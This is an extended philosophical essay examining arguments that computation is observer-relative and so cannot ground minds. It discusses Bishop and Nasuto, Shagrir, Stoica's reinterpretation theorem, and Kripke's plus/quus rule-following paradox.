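An opponent in *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death* argued that using the box to compute a sum means, in practice, reading two digits from a list, converting them to binary, setting the switches, looking at the lamps, converting the result back and writing it on another sheet. The opponent added that a computer with a scanner, a printer and some means of moving the switches could do the same. HalfManHalfWit disagreed, because the computer only handles numerals, while a person thinks of the numbers they stand for, just as someone who reads the word "dog" thinks of a dog.

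On this interpretation, the second step is about what Alice has in mind, but a weaker interpretation concerns only what she does. Suppose Alice and Bob each run a fruit stall and use identical boxes to work out orders. A customer asks for two apples and then for one more. Alice sets her switches and counts out three apples, while Bob, who is computing x + y + 1, counts out four. Anyone can see the difference without knowing what either is thinking. If Alice counts out four by accident, she takes one back, which shows that she made a mistake and was not computing a different function.

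If a consistent practice of this kind is enough, the argument fails, because a machine could take part in it by releasing three apples and retrieving a fourth that fell out by accident. The second step would give no reason to think that Alice has anything a computing system lacks. The argument needs the stronger claim that Alice means the sum in a way that goes beyond anything she does. Her main evidence is her own awareness of what she means, but the philosopher Saul Kripke doubted that even this could show that she means addition.

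Some people who reject computationalism are sympathetic to the practical interpretation. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, discuss a chess program that could also control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. If practices settle what a program is doing, they might also settle what Alice is doing with her box, in which case we would not need a further fact in her head to explain it.

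### Whether the larger system is as open as the box

HalfManHalfWit objected that someone has to interpret the proposed machine's numerals too. Suppose a person has learned to read "1" as two, "2" as one and "3" as six. When the machine scans "2" and "1" and prints "3", this person will think it has computed Charlie's function, which gives 6 for the inputs 1 and 2.

The example doesn't work for the whole table. Charlie's function gives 4 for the inputs 2 and 0. The machine would scan "1" and "0" and print "1", so the numeral "1" would have to mean two on the first sheet and four on the second. A person who uses the same numerals for questions and answers cannot read the machine this way. A better example is to let each numeral n stand for 2^n, so that the machine multiplies, as a slide rule does. This works for every sum, even if the user feeds the answers back in as new questions. HalfManHalfWit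 was therefore right that the numerals alone do not fix one reading.

Elsewhere in *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*, HalfManHalfWit imagined attaching parts of the user to the box. If we add whatever brain tissue lets Alice settle on a reading, an observer will find only a pattern of activity, which the observer can interpret in several ways. If we add the whole of Alice and send her questions on cards, she might take a circle to mean 0 when the sender meant 1. She and the sender would then disagree about what the larger system computes.

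This last case shows the flaw in the third step, because the sender could misunderstand Alice's cards just as easily if her mind were not a computation. One opponent similarly argued that other people can reinterpret anything a brain produces, so this test would rule out brains as well as computers. HalfManHalfWit could answer that Alice knows what she means, whatever the sender thinks. But then the fact that outsiders can re-read a system does not show that the system has no reading of its own, which is what the argument needs to show about computing systems.

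In *Why Consciousness is not Computation*, HalfManHalfWit gave a reason that does not depend on outsiders. Suppose you arrange your books by thickness and list your maternal ancestors by generation. Each forms a single sequence, so the books can serve as a model of the ancestors. If *Moby Dick* stands for Delilah and *The Old Man and the Sea* stands for Ethel, you can tell that Delilah was Ethel's ancestor because her book is thicker. But the same shelf could model the ages of your neighbours equally well. HalfManHalfWit held that a computer shares only this kind of structure with whatever it computes, and that the structure never determines what it is a structure of. The mathematician Max Newman had raised a similar problem, that we can learn only how many things there are from a description of pure structure. More computation would add more structure without fixing what any of it is about.

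This would establish the third step if a computing system had only structure, but physical computers also have causal connections to particular things. An apple in front of a robot's camera may cause an internal state that makes the robot's arm reach for the apple. The robot's circuits might have the same structure as your neighbours' ages, but your neighbours don't affect how it behaves. HalfManHalfWit could say that these connections are just more structure for someone to interpret, but whether an apple caused a certain state does not depend on an interpreter.

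HalfManHalfWit thought that a robot never interprets what it sees. In a simple robot that moves towards light, the light causes a current in a sensor and the current drives a motor. Searle made a related point that if the Chinese Room were put inside a robot, the camera would supply more symbols and the output symbols would drive the motors, but the person inside would still understand nothing. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and cite Alexander Lerchner's argument that a robot's program never deals with the world itself, because sensors turn light or heat into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into digits, and the program works only on the digits. These arguments may show that a camera does not create understanding, but they do not show that the robot is as open to re-reading as the box. The robot's connections to the world give us reasons to prefer some readings to others.

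Another poster argued that natural selection could choose between computations, because a dragonfly that miscalculates the path of its prey may starve. HalfManHalfWit replied that selection acts only on behaviour. This is a good answer as far as relabelling goes, because a dragonfly that misses its prey has a brain that works differently from one that catches it, whereas two readings of the same brain are compatible with the same flight. The flight could still make one of those readings more reasonable than the other.

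Opponents of computationalism also disagree about whether complexity reduces the number of possible readings. HalfManHalfWit claimed that the number of computations a system can be taken to perform is the product of the numbers for its parts, so larger systems have more readings. Bishop and Nasuto say instead that the number of consistent readings falls as complexity rises. Engineers could build Alice's box from three AND gates, one OR gate and three gates that detect whether their two inputs differ. If we can relabel each wire of a gate separately, each AND or OR gate has 8 possible functions and each of the others has 2, which gives a product of 8^4 × 2^3 = 32,768. Yet relabelling the switches and lamps gives only 128 functions for the whole box, because the gates share wires and the labels on the internal wires make no difference to which numbers go in and come out. But each extra switch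 or lamp doubles the number of ways to label the box. Neither claim is therefore right in general, and we can't work out how many readings a brain has from its complexity alone.

### From gates to consciousness

Bishop and Nasuto extend the argument from meaning to consciousness. They start with a gate that an observer can read as either AND or OR, and infer that computational structure alone cannot be the basis of consciousness, because it has significance only for an observer. Their reasoning seems to be that being conscious cannot consist in computing something, because what a system computes depends on an observer and its being conscious does not.

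They attribute the point about observers to a paper they wrote with three colleagues, *Abstract Platforms of Computation* (Spencer, Roesch et al., 2013). *Abstract Platforms of Computation* describes computers as physical systems whose natural behaviour someone has constrained so that their states can carry meaning. A sundial is one example. The paper says that the meaning must come from an observer, but that the observer could be another machine or another layer of computation. For example, one layer of a digital computer treats voltages as binary digits, and a higher layer treats those digits as letters.

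The 2013 paper does not discuss the two readings of a gate or draw any conclusion about consciousness. Spencer and colleagues hoped their approach would help people discuss the computational capacity of the brain. If a layer of computation can be an observer, showing that computation depends on an observer does not show that it depends on a mind. Bishop and Nasuto need a further argument that the observer cannot be computational.

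Williams (2024), in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Williams shows that a single change to a memory of six rows of seven bits each can count as four different computations. On one reading, the bits are the pixels of a letter N and the change draws a vertical line. Williams holds that the link between a physical system and what it represents cannot be purely computational, and that a theory of consciousness must also say what the system is made of. The example supports the claim about representation better than the claim about material, because knowing what the memory is made of would not tell us whether its bits are pixels.

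Computationalists can reply that these arguments attack a view they don't hold. In *Objections to Computationalism*, Miłkowski defends the view that brains are information-processing mechanisms and says that practically all the popular objections misinterpret it. Ryota Kanai gives a more specific reply, which Bishop and Nasuto discuss. He says that a mechanism, unlike a map, does not need a mapmaker. Relabelling voltages does not change how they affect one another, and Kanai thinks that consciousness depends on this causal organisation, not on the labels.

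Bishop and Nasuto give two answers. The first is that "the right causal organisation" is an abstract type, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But the same is true of "metabolism", on which they base their own account of consciousness. People decide how to define metabolism, but whether a cell meets the definition is a fact about the cell. Their second answer is that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one had a metabolism, and only that one would have anything at stake in what happened to it. This may be a good reason to reject Kanai's theory, but it is irrelevant to whether a gate computes AND or OR.

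*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) draws a narrower conclusion from the gate example. The example is a problem for theories that explain consciousness by what a system's states represent without requiring a further part that uses those representations. A theory that requires such a part avoids this objection, but it must still explain how the part's activity favours one reading.

### Interpreters inside and outside the device

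HalfManHalfWit argued that if a reading needs an interpreter, it needs something outside the device, on the grounds that a computing system cannot interpret itself. Suppose that a device computes only when something interprets it, and that the interpreter is a computation in the same device. The computation then depends on the interpretation, which depends on the computation, so neither can start.

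One opponent objected that neither the interpretation nor the computation has to come first. A bulb is lit if and only if it is glowing, and nobody thinks this makes glowing bulbs impossible. But "lit" and "glowing" describe the same state. HalfManHalfWit meant that the interpretation is supposed to explain why there is a computation at all, which it cannot do if the computation has to explain the interpretation. The objection therefore misses the point unless being interpreted and computing are also the same state, which the opponent asserted but did not show.

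The circle depends on the assumption that every computation needs an interpretation. Many philosophers would reject this, at least if interpretation means an act of reading. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a common view that internal states often have meaning because of the causal role they play in a larger system. On this view, what a lamp stands for may depend on something outside the lamp, such as a motor it controls, but nobody has to interpret it. The motor may be part of the same machine as the lamp.

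On HalfManHalfWit's own theory, the brain does not need an outside interpreter either, because matter has intrinsic properties that physics does not describe, and a brain can use them to read its own states. HalfManHalfWit accepted that a machine might be conscious because of such properties, but not because of its computations. The theory avoids Searle's question about the user, but only by giving the brain an ability to read itself that no computation could have. A computationalist could also do without a user by finding something in the brain, or in its connections with the body and the world, that makes one reading correct without first having to be read.

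## The argument that a computational brain would hold many minds at once

If nothing in a brain or its surroundings makes one reading correct, a computationalist could accept every reading that fits. But if the right computation is enough for a mind, a brain that carried out several such computations would have several minds. Hemmo and Shenker call this the many-minds problem. Each mind would belong to the whole brain, at the same time as the others. This differs from the unproblematic claim that different parts of a brain do different jobs.

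### Whether a brain can possess two minds

In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir criticizes Chalmers, a computationalist. Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks, but Shagrir argues that they allow a single system to have two minds.

In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir argues from gates with three voltage levels, like the one that is AND or OR depending on how we group the middle level. A second gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and otherwise in the middle. This gate is AND under both groupings, but its state can differ between them. If both inputs are in the middle range, at 3 volts, the gate takes 0 and 0 to 0 under one grouping, and 1 and 1 to 1 under the other. Shagrir infers that one machine could run the same mind-producing program in two states at once. One mind might experience the ball in front of it as wholly red and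 the other as wholly blue, and neither would have to be aware of the other.

The recipe doesn't work for every gate. If a NOT gate receives a middle voltage, the input is 0 on one grouping, so the output must be high, but 1 on the other, so the output must be low. One of Shagrir's own examples has the same fault. He describes a gate that is supposed to be XOR (true when exactly one input is true) on one grouping and NAND (false only when both inputs are true) on the other. With 3 volts on one wire and 7 on the other, XOR requires a high output and NAND a low one.

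An engineer could repair the construction by using four voltage levels, so that each wire carries two independent digits. But one reading would then have to group the first level with the third and the second with the fourth, and Shagrir wanted to avoid grouping unconnected ranges. The repaired machine would also be much like a computer running two programs at once. Chalmers had already said that a future computer running two complex AI programs might have two minds, and this did not trouble him.

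Shagrir thinks he should. One reason is that the extra minds would be deluded and would not influence what the body does. Another is that the mental is supposed to depend on the physical, but here one physical state goes with two different minds. He also doubts that computational sufficiency could still be the conceptual foundation of a science of the mind. The second reason seems the weakest, because a computationalist can say that the physical state determines the whole set of minds. One could also stipulate that only the most detailed computation in a system produces a mind, which for Shagrir's machine would be the one with three values. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, since people would then lose their minds if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

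Hemmo and Shenker say that, as far as we know from experience, each of us has a single whole mind. But if minds that share a brain are unaware of one another, each will seem to itself to be the only one, so we can't tell from ordinary experience whether there are others.

### Stoica's theorem

The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica thinks that a reader can nevertheless find evidence against the extra minds. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) begins with a theorem about ordinary computers. It applies to any program that takes n bits as input, keeps that input in memory, keeps its result once it has one, and includes a clock that never returns to an earlier state. The final state of such a program for one input can be reinterpreted as its final state for any other input (Theorem 1).

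To prove it, we start the computer once for each of the 2^n possible inputs, with the rest of its memory the same each time, and list the states that follow. Stoica calls each series of states a history. Two histories can't be in the same state at the same step, because their stored inputs differ. A state can't occur at two steps either, because the clock would show different times. Every state on the list therefore belongs to exactly one history and one step.

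We swap two histories, so that each state in one stands for the state at the same step of the other. The computer's rule still holds, because consecutive states in one history stand for consecutive states in the other. If F is the rule that takes each state to the next and R is the re-reading, then R(F(s)) = F(R(s)) for every state s before the last step.

A program that adds two one-digit binary numbers has four histories. Here we swap the first and the last:

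| Stored input | Result | Input after the swap | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 00 | 1, 1 | 10 |
| 0, 1 | 01 | 0, 1 | 01 |
| 1, 0 | 01 | 1, 0 | 01 |
| 1, 1 | 10 | 0, 0 | 00 |

The other two histories can stay where they are or change places, so two re-readings swap the chosen pair. In general, the remaining 2^n − 2 histories can go in any order, which gives at least (2^n − 2)! re-readings. For a program with four input bits, matching the four switches on Alice's box, this minimum is 14!, or about 87 billion. For six bits it is 62!, or about 3.1 × 10^85.

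Alice and Bob attributed different functions to one box, whereas Stoica's re-readings keep the function and change the input. The program adds under every reading, but the numbers it adds differ. This resembles Shagrir's machine that runs one program in two states. The theorem also avoids Chalmers's main objection to Putnam, because each re-reading covers every possible input, not just one run. It is closer to Chalmers's example of a rock with a clock and a dial, and the stored input corresponds to the dial.

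The proof works, but it relies on a very permissive notion of a reading. A reading may assign meanings to whole states of the computer in any way, even by a rule that changes at every clock tick. Stoica defends this by appealing to a principle he finds throughout computer science, that a machine's states need not share the internal structure of the data they represent.

### Six coins and sixty-four answers

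Stoica also wrote a program to show that the alternative computations happen. In its example, two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin fairly. Each of the six coins can go to either friend, so there are 2^6 = 64 ways to split them. The coins are worth 60 cents in total, so each friend should get 30 cents, and whoever gets the 25-cent coin needs exactly one 5-cent coin. Either friend can get the 25-cent coin, and any of the three 5-cent coins can go with it, so 6 of the 64 splits are fair.

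The program represents a split by giving each coin a sign, +1 if it goes to the first friend and −1 if it goes to the second. It multiplies each coin's value by its sign and adds up the results. The total is 0 if and only if the split is fair. The program checks only the split that gives every coin to the first friend. The total is 60, so that split is unfair. The final state is the list (60, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is the total followed by the six signs.

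To obtain the result for another split, Stoica multiplies this list by a matrix R. Let v be the row of coin values and S the matrix that changes the old signs into the new ones. In blocks, R is

| | First column | Remaining columns |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | vS − v |
| Remaining rows | 0 | S |

Suppose the first friend gets one 5-cent coin and the 25-cent coin, so that the signs are +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1. The first row of R is then (1, 0, −10, −10, −20, −20, 0), and the new total is

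60 − 10 − 10 − 20 − 20 = 0

The decoded state correctly shows a fair split, although the program checked only an unfair one. With a different R for each split, we can decode all 64 answers. Stoica concludes that the computer carried out all these computations in parallel, in encrypted form.

R may have a simpler explanation. Each number in its first row is twice the value of a coin that moves to the second friend, so R subtracts those coins from the old total. Whoever constructs R has to know what the coins are worth and which of them move, and that is enough to work out the answer without the program. Stoica considers a version of this objection and agrees that R is equivalent to undoing the original computation, changing the signs and computing again. He replies that he applied R directly, not in those three stages, and that it does turn one result into another.

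Combining the stages into one matrix beforehand only moves the work into the matrix, so this does not show that the computer did the work. Imagine a computer that stores the six signs, lets its clock run and never adds anything. Its final state is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying this by a matrix whose first row is (1, 5, −5, −5, −10, −10, 25) again gives 0 for the same fair split. Similar matrices give the other 63 answers. Decoding works equally well on a computer that did no sums, so its success is poor evidence that a computer carried them out.

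Stoica compares his re-readings to encrypted computing, in which a server processes data it cannot decrypt and the owner decrypts the result. The comparison is helpful because the server clearly does the computing in that case. The owner can use the same key for many results without repeating any of the server's calculations, but the coin decoder needs a new matrix for every split, and the matrix contains the coin values.

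Finding a fair split of a long list of numbers is a hard problem that would become easy if a computer could deliver every answer in the time it takes to deliver one. Stoica concedes that his method does not achieve this, because reading out all the answers requires a separate transformation for each, which takes time proportional to 2^n. He thinks the answers exist before anyone reads them out, but a critic could reply that the transformations produce them.

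### The reader who finds their own thoughts consistent

Stoica next imagines that the server runs an AI that comments on each number it works out, for example by saying that seven reminds it of Snow White. By Theorem 1, some enormous decoding key turns the server's final state into one in which the AI worked out a different number and made a different comment. Another key would turn an AI trained on the history of our world into one trained on the history of the *Star Wars* universe. Stoica concludes that a computer can't think unambiguously of anything, even a number.

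He extends the theorem to analogue and quantum systems whose histories neither cross nor repeat. He thinks that brains qualify because they hold memories and change irreversibly. If thinking is computation, a brain must therefore hold many contradictory minds. To show that his reader's brain does not, he asks the reader to consider these points:

1. A re-reading of your brain could contain any view of the world, including absurd ones, such as that you live on the tenth floor of a one-storey house.
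2. There are far more ways to be inconsistent than to be consistent, so consistent minds are a tiny minority of the readings. This is true even among those that include a memory of reading Stoica's paper.
3. If all the readings were minds and you were equally likely to be any of them, you would almost certainly be one of the inconsistent ones.
4. You find that your view of the world is reasonably consistent, so the other readings are probably not minds.

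Since those readings are computations as much as any other, Stoica concludes that being a mind takes more than computation. He says that people can run this test only on themselves, because if other people's brains contained inconsistent minds, we would still talk only to the ones coherent enough to hold a conversation.

He also puts the argument in terms of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the mind is a computation, and C the event that it is consistent. He sets the probability of C at 1 if H is false, because a mind that isn't a computation gets its data from the real world. If H is true, he sets it at some tiny number ε. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

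P(H | C) = ε P(H) / (ε P(H) + P(not H))

If ε is one in a million, a reader who starts undecided about H should end up giving it a probability of about one in a million. Even a reader who starts with only a one-in-a-million doubt about H should end up at about 50/50.

Stoica answers the appeal to natural selection much as HalfManHalfWit did. The inconsistent minds would share a body that behaves well, so they would survive along with it. He answers the complaint that the test relies on introspection by saying that checking a mathematical proof also relies on one's own memory and reasoning.

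That reply underestimates the difficulty. The reader observes only that their own thoughts seem consistent, not C itself, and an inconsistent mind might have the same impression. Stoica mentions dreams in which a text changes when the dreamer looks away, but dreamers often notice nothing wrong. If many inconsistent minds would also judge themselves consistent, passing the test is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. Stoica admits that a consistent simulated mind could follow his reasoning and wrongly conclude that it was not a computation.

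The argument also assumes that the reader is a random draw from all the minds in the brain. If all of them exist, so do the few consistent ones, and each of those will find itself consistent. That discovery is evidence against H only if the reader was equally likely to have been any of the other minds.

Stoica defends the equal weights by pointing out that the re-readings preserve the brain's dynamics. In *Are observers reducible to structures?* (2023), a follow-up about physics in general, he says that any other weighting would bring in a preferred description "by a sleight of hand". But the symmetry shows only that the dynamics favour no reading. The brain's connections to the world might still favour some, since a re-reading that preserves how the brain changes need not preserve its connections to the apple on the table. Codebook length might too, since some readings need far longer codebooks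 than others. If a reading's weight fell steeply enough as its codebook got longer, a few readings with short codebooks could outweigh all the rest.

The most important assumption is that every codebook produces a mind. ε is tiny only if this is true, but H claims only that the mind is a computation. Suppose an undecided reader gives half of their credence to the view that the mind is not a computation, a quarter to computationalism with every codebook allowed, and a quarter to a stricter computationalism whose minds are nearly all consistent. Finding oneself consistent would nearly eliminate the second view and leave the ratio between the other two almost unchanged. The total probability of computationalism would fall only from 1/2 to about 1/3.

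### Whether stricter rules would abolish universal computers

Stoica argues that computationalists cannot adopt the stricter view. A universal machine can simulate every other computing machine, and ordinary programmable computers approximate this within the limits of their memory. He claims to prove that if a physical system could implement a computation only when its states had the same structure as the data, there would be no universal machines. As evidence, he cites a universal Turing machine with only two symbols and 18 internal states. It can simulate machines with many more of both, so its structure must differ from theirs.

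This is correct if "the same structure" means the same number of symbols and internal states. Chalmers's requirement that each part of the computation have its own region is much weaker. A machine with two symbols can simulate one with 100 by representing each symbol as a block of seven cells, which has 2^7 = 128 possible patterns. Each simulated symbol still has its own region, even though the region has seven parts and the symbol isn't divided into parts.

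Stoica anticipates something like this. He says that we can take any simulation, work backwards from the simulated machine, and call whatever we find in the physical system a pattern. The restriction would then exclude nothing. But in the coin example, a rule that requires separate regions would allow the program's own reading and reject the decoded one. The program's final state has the total and the six signs in separate places. In the decoded state for the fair split above, the new total depends on the old total and on four of the stored signs, so it has no region of its own.

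However, a rule of this kind can easily be too strict. Chalmers raises this problem for data that moves around a computer's memory, and it also arises for the error-correcting codes that Stoica mentions, which store data in a very different form to protect it from faults. Some of these codes spread several bits over the same physical components, and it would be strange if a computer stopped computing because its engineers had protected its memory this way. Stoica's examples therefore show that the right condition is hard to state, but not that every condition would rule out universal computers.

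### From consistent thoughts to knowledge of the world

In the follow-up, Stoica bases the argument on a person's knowledge of their surroundings instead of the consistency of their thoughts. Quantum physics represents the state of the universe as a vector and physical properties, such as position, as operators that act on it. He argues that infinitely many sets of operators could represent positions without changing the form of the laws of motion. Under some of these choices, the vector contains a system with exactly the structure of a given observer but in different surroundings.

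Stoica (2025), in *What makes you an observer?*, describes someone who thinks there is a red apple on the kitchen table. Under another choice of operators, a system with the same structure has a green apple on its table, or no apple. If every such system were an observer and all surroundings were equally likely, an observer's memories would be no better than guesses. Stoica infers that not all of these systems are observers, because we do know things about the world. He also draws this conclusion in *Sentient observers and the ontology of spacetime* (2024).

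Stoica stresses that this version starts from physics, not introspection. It is also more ambitious, because he directs it against any theory that explains minds by structure or function alone, including those that add conditions to computation. He concludes that matter must have an intrinsic nature that makes only some of these systems observers, a conclusion that resembles HalfManHalfWit's theory.

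Stoica argues that neither the Second Law of Thermodynamics nor natural selection rules out the mistaken systems. Physicists commonly explain the Second Law by the very special state in which the universe began, and that state may also help explain why memories are reliable. Stoica replies that the same state looks quite ordinary under other choices of operators. As for natural selection, he argues that a system with false memories may soon perish, but infinitely many others like it will exist at every later moment.

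The new version still needs equal weights, and it assumes that an observer's structure extends no further than the observer or, at most, the room. Many functionalists would include the causal connections between a memory and the thing remembered. The system with the green apple would then lack the right structure, because no red apple caused its memory. Stoica is right that any condition about structure will also hold under other choices of operators, but a condition that requires memories to come from the things they represent will hold only under choices that give the observer largely accurate memories.

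## Whether human thought itself has one determinate meaning

The arguments against computationalism rely on Alice's own statement that she uses her box to add. The box-and-user dilemma, for example, contrasts her single reading with the many that fit any computing system. If her own thoughts fit many readings too, the contrast disappears. Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) gives the best-known reason to think that they do. Kripke presented it as an argument that struck him when he read Ludwig Wittgenstein, and warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his wording.

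### Plus and quus

Suppose that Alice has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because until now she has used "plus" for a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but doubts that "plus", as Alice used it, stood for the sum. Everyone has only added numbers up to some limit, so if Alice has already added numbers as large as 57, the sceptic can choose a larger one.

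According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic's challenge differs from ordinary doubts about knowledge because the sceptic allows Alice a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find the fact that made "plus" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that there was none. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* divides the challenge into two demands. Alice must find something that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus, and it must show why she ought to answer 125.

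Her past answers don't help, since plus and quus agree on all of them. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's explanation that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of the function. Alice might reply that she learned a general method, not a list of examples. To add x and y, she counts out heaps of x and y marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap formed by combining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, so explaining one rule by another only moves the question to the second rule.

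Even if meaning plus had a distinctive feel, as a headache does, Alice could not tell from that feel how to answer 68 + 57. A mental picture of two heaps coming together would not help her either, because someone who quadds could have the same picture. If she thought the sentence "I mean plus, not quus", the sceptic would ask what she meant by "plus" in that sentence.

She could also point out that plus is simpler than quus. Kripke replied that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about what someone meant, but only if there is a fact about what they meant. Someone who already knew all the facts would not need simplicity as a guide. This is a good reply if simplicity is merely evidence, but Lewis gave simplicity a different role in the 1980s. He suggested that naturalness helps determine what people mean, so that Alice would mean plus partly because it is more natural than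 quus. The same idea would let us say that a calculator adds rather than quadds. But it would not settle whether the gate in the earlier example computes AND or OR, because the two functions are equally simple.

Finally, Alice could say it is a basic fact about her that she means plus, and that nothing else explains it. Kripke admitted that this might be impossible to refute but called it "desperate". A single state of a finite mind would somehow have to settle the answers to infinitely many sums, and Alice would have to know directly what it settled.

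### What Alice would answer

Many philosophers look for the missing fact in a person's dispositions, meaning what the person would do under various conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, Alice may have meant plus because she would have answered 125 if someone had asked.

Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. A person who answered one sum a second for a hundred years would answer about three billion. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read to the end in a lifetime. The sceptic can define a function that matches addition for every sum Alice could manage and gives 5 for the rest, and her dispositions won't show that she means addition rather than this function.

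A defender of dispositions may say that Alice would give the sum if she had a larger brain and a longer life. Kripke thought that we have no idea what she would do then, since she might go mad or start to quadd. If we add that the larger brain would let her carry out her intentions, we assume that she already intends to add. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered in 1990 that scientists idealise in this way all the time. They accept the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules had no size. But physicists can use the law to identify which features of a gas to idealise, whereas we must already know that Alice is adding, and not quadding, to know which of her limitations to remove.

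A better answer appeals to her method. To add 68 and 57 on paper, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. With the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, she can add numbers of any length. To quadd, she would also need to check whether either number was 57 or more, and she makes no such check. Adding and quadding would therefore involve different processes in her, and a psychologist might be able to detect the difference. The sceptic can move the limit to the millionth column, which she will never reach, but quadding would then require her to keep count of the columns, and she doesn't do that either.

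The method therefore gives us some reason to say that she is adding, without assuming anything about her intentions, but it doesn't show that she ought to follow the method. If someone regularly says that 6 + 5 is 10, 6 + 6 is 11 and 6 + 7 is 12, we would normally say that this person means plus and makes mistakes. But if what people mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, this person means another function and makes no mistakes. Kripke regarded this as the main difficulty, because a disposition is a fact about what Alice will or would do, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to determine what she should do.

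### When a machine counts as broken

Alice might say that she resembles an adding machine, whose mechanism fixes every answer. Kripke replied that a real machine has finitely many parts and can break. If its gears slip or its wires melt, it may give an answer that we call wrong because we know someone built it to add. Kripke imagined a programmer who wanted to exploit the melting of the wires, and for whom the machine we call broken would work perfectly. We can inspect the machine and find a melted wire, but whether that is a fault depends on what the machine was for.

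Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, develops this point with a wire that the computer scientist Edward Stabler described in 1987 in an attempt to refute Kripke. The wire puts out as many pulses of voltage as it receives, so Stabler took it to compute the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. Suppose that the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and that nothing comes out if more go in. It then also fits "quidentity", which returns n for numbers up to 10 and 0 for larger ones. (Ramos-Díaz has quidentity return n only for numbers below 10, but the wire transmits ten pulses, so it would not fit that function at 10.) When eleven pulses go in and none come out, the wire has failed if it computes identity but has given the correct answer if it computes quidentity.

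Stabler's definition of computing refers to what a device would do if it kept operating normally for long enough. Ramos-Díaz, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, objects that normal operation for an identity device is not normal operation for a quidentity device. Nobody can say which conditions are normal without first deciding what the wire is supposed to compute. Some philosophers try to base a standard of normal operation on the effects for which natural selection preserved a body part, which would not require a designer.

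Ramos-Díaz argues that without a standard of some kind, the wire follows neither rule, because no device can follow two incompatible rules at once and nothing physical about the wire excludes either of them. A physicalist could accept this, at least for rules that cover infinitely many numbers. The wire would still compute a function with eleven rows, for the numbers from 0 to 10, as long as each pulse stands for one. Similarly, Alice's box has only sixteen settings, so a reader can check them all and rule out any quus-like deviation within the table. Bob's reading survives this check because it depends on what the switches and lamps stand for, not on unexamined cases.

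Computationalism raises the question of whether human thought has a more determinate meaning than the states of a wire. Kripke thought that a machine's designer settles which program it runs, but the sceptic can ask whether the designer's own thoughts have one determinate meaning. If no fact settles what the designer meant by "plus", the designer's plan can't make it a fact that the machine adds.

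### Agreement with other speakers

Kripke found the sceptic's conclusion incredible, but he read Wittgenstein as accepting one part of it, that no fact about Alice makes "plus" mean plus. On this reading, Wittgenstein then asked when people are entitled to say that she means plus, and how saying so is useful to them. They are entitled to say it if her answers agree with theirs often enough. It is useful because they then know what to expect from her. For example, a customer who buys 68 apples and 57 pears from her stall can expect her to charge for 125 pieces of fruit. Kripke called this a sceptical solution because it keeps the practice of saying what people mean but gives up the fact that was supposed to justify it. It also implies that we can't describe a person considered entirely alone as following a rule.

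Kripke offered agreement only as a description of what people do. If he had offered it as the fact that fixes what Alice means, two objections would be decisive. One is that a community has also given only finitely many answers. The other, which Feser (2013) repeats from Searle in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, is that the sceptic can ask whether by "agreement" we mean agreement or "quagreement". The more serious problem is that Kripke's description leaves out something we seem to know, which is that Alice could be right about a sum when everyone around her was wrong.

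The sceptical solution also does not support a contrast between minds and machines. Its conditions concern a speaker's answers and their place in other people's lives, and a machine could presumably give the right answers. People might refuse to say that the machine meant plus, but they would need some other reason.

### Readings that never come apart

Quus eventually gives a different answer from plus, but some rival readings never produce such a difference, and these are closer to Bob's way of reading the box. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Quine held that the linguist could adjust the rest of the translation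 to suit any of the three, and that no fact made one translation correct. Searle objected that he knew he meant rabbits, not parts of rabbits, so there must be more to meaning than behaviour. Kripke's sceptic is harder to answer this way because he already lets Alice appeal to anything in her mind.

Putnam gave a more general argument in the late 1970s and early 1980s, using model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations of formal languages. A model of a theory is an interpretation that makes all the theory's sentences true. The slide-rule reading is a simple example. If each of Alice's numerals n stands for 2^n and "plus" stands for multiplication, every true statement about addition stays true and every false one stays false.

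The same thing works for any theory. Take a model and pair each object in it with a different object. Let every name stand for the partner of the object it stood for before, and let every predicate apply to the partners of the objects it applied to before. No sentence changes its truth value. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam showed how to keep the truth value the same in all possible circumstances as well. His example was the sentence "A cat is on a mat":

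| Circumstances | "Cat" stands for | "Mat" stands for | The sentence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

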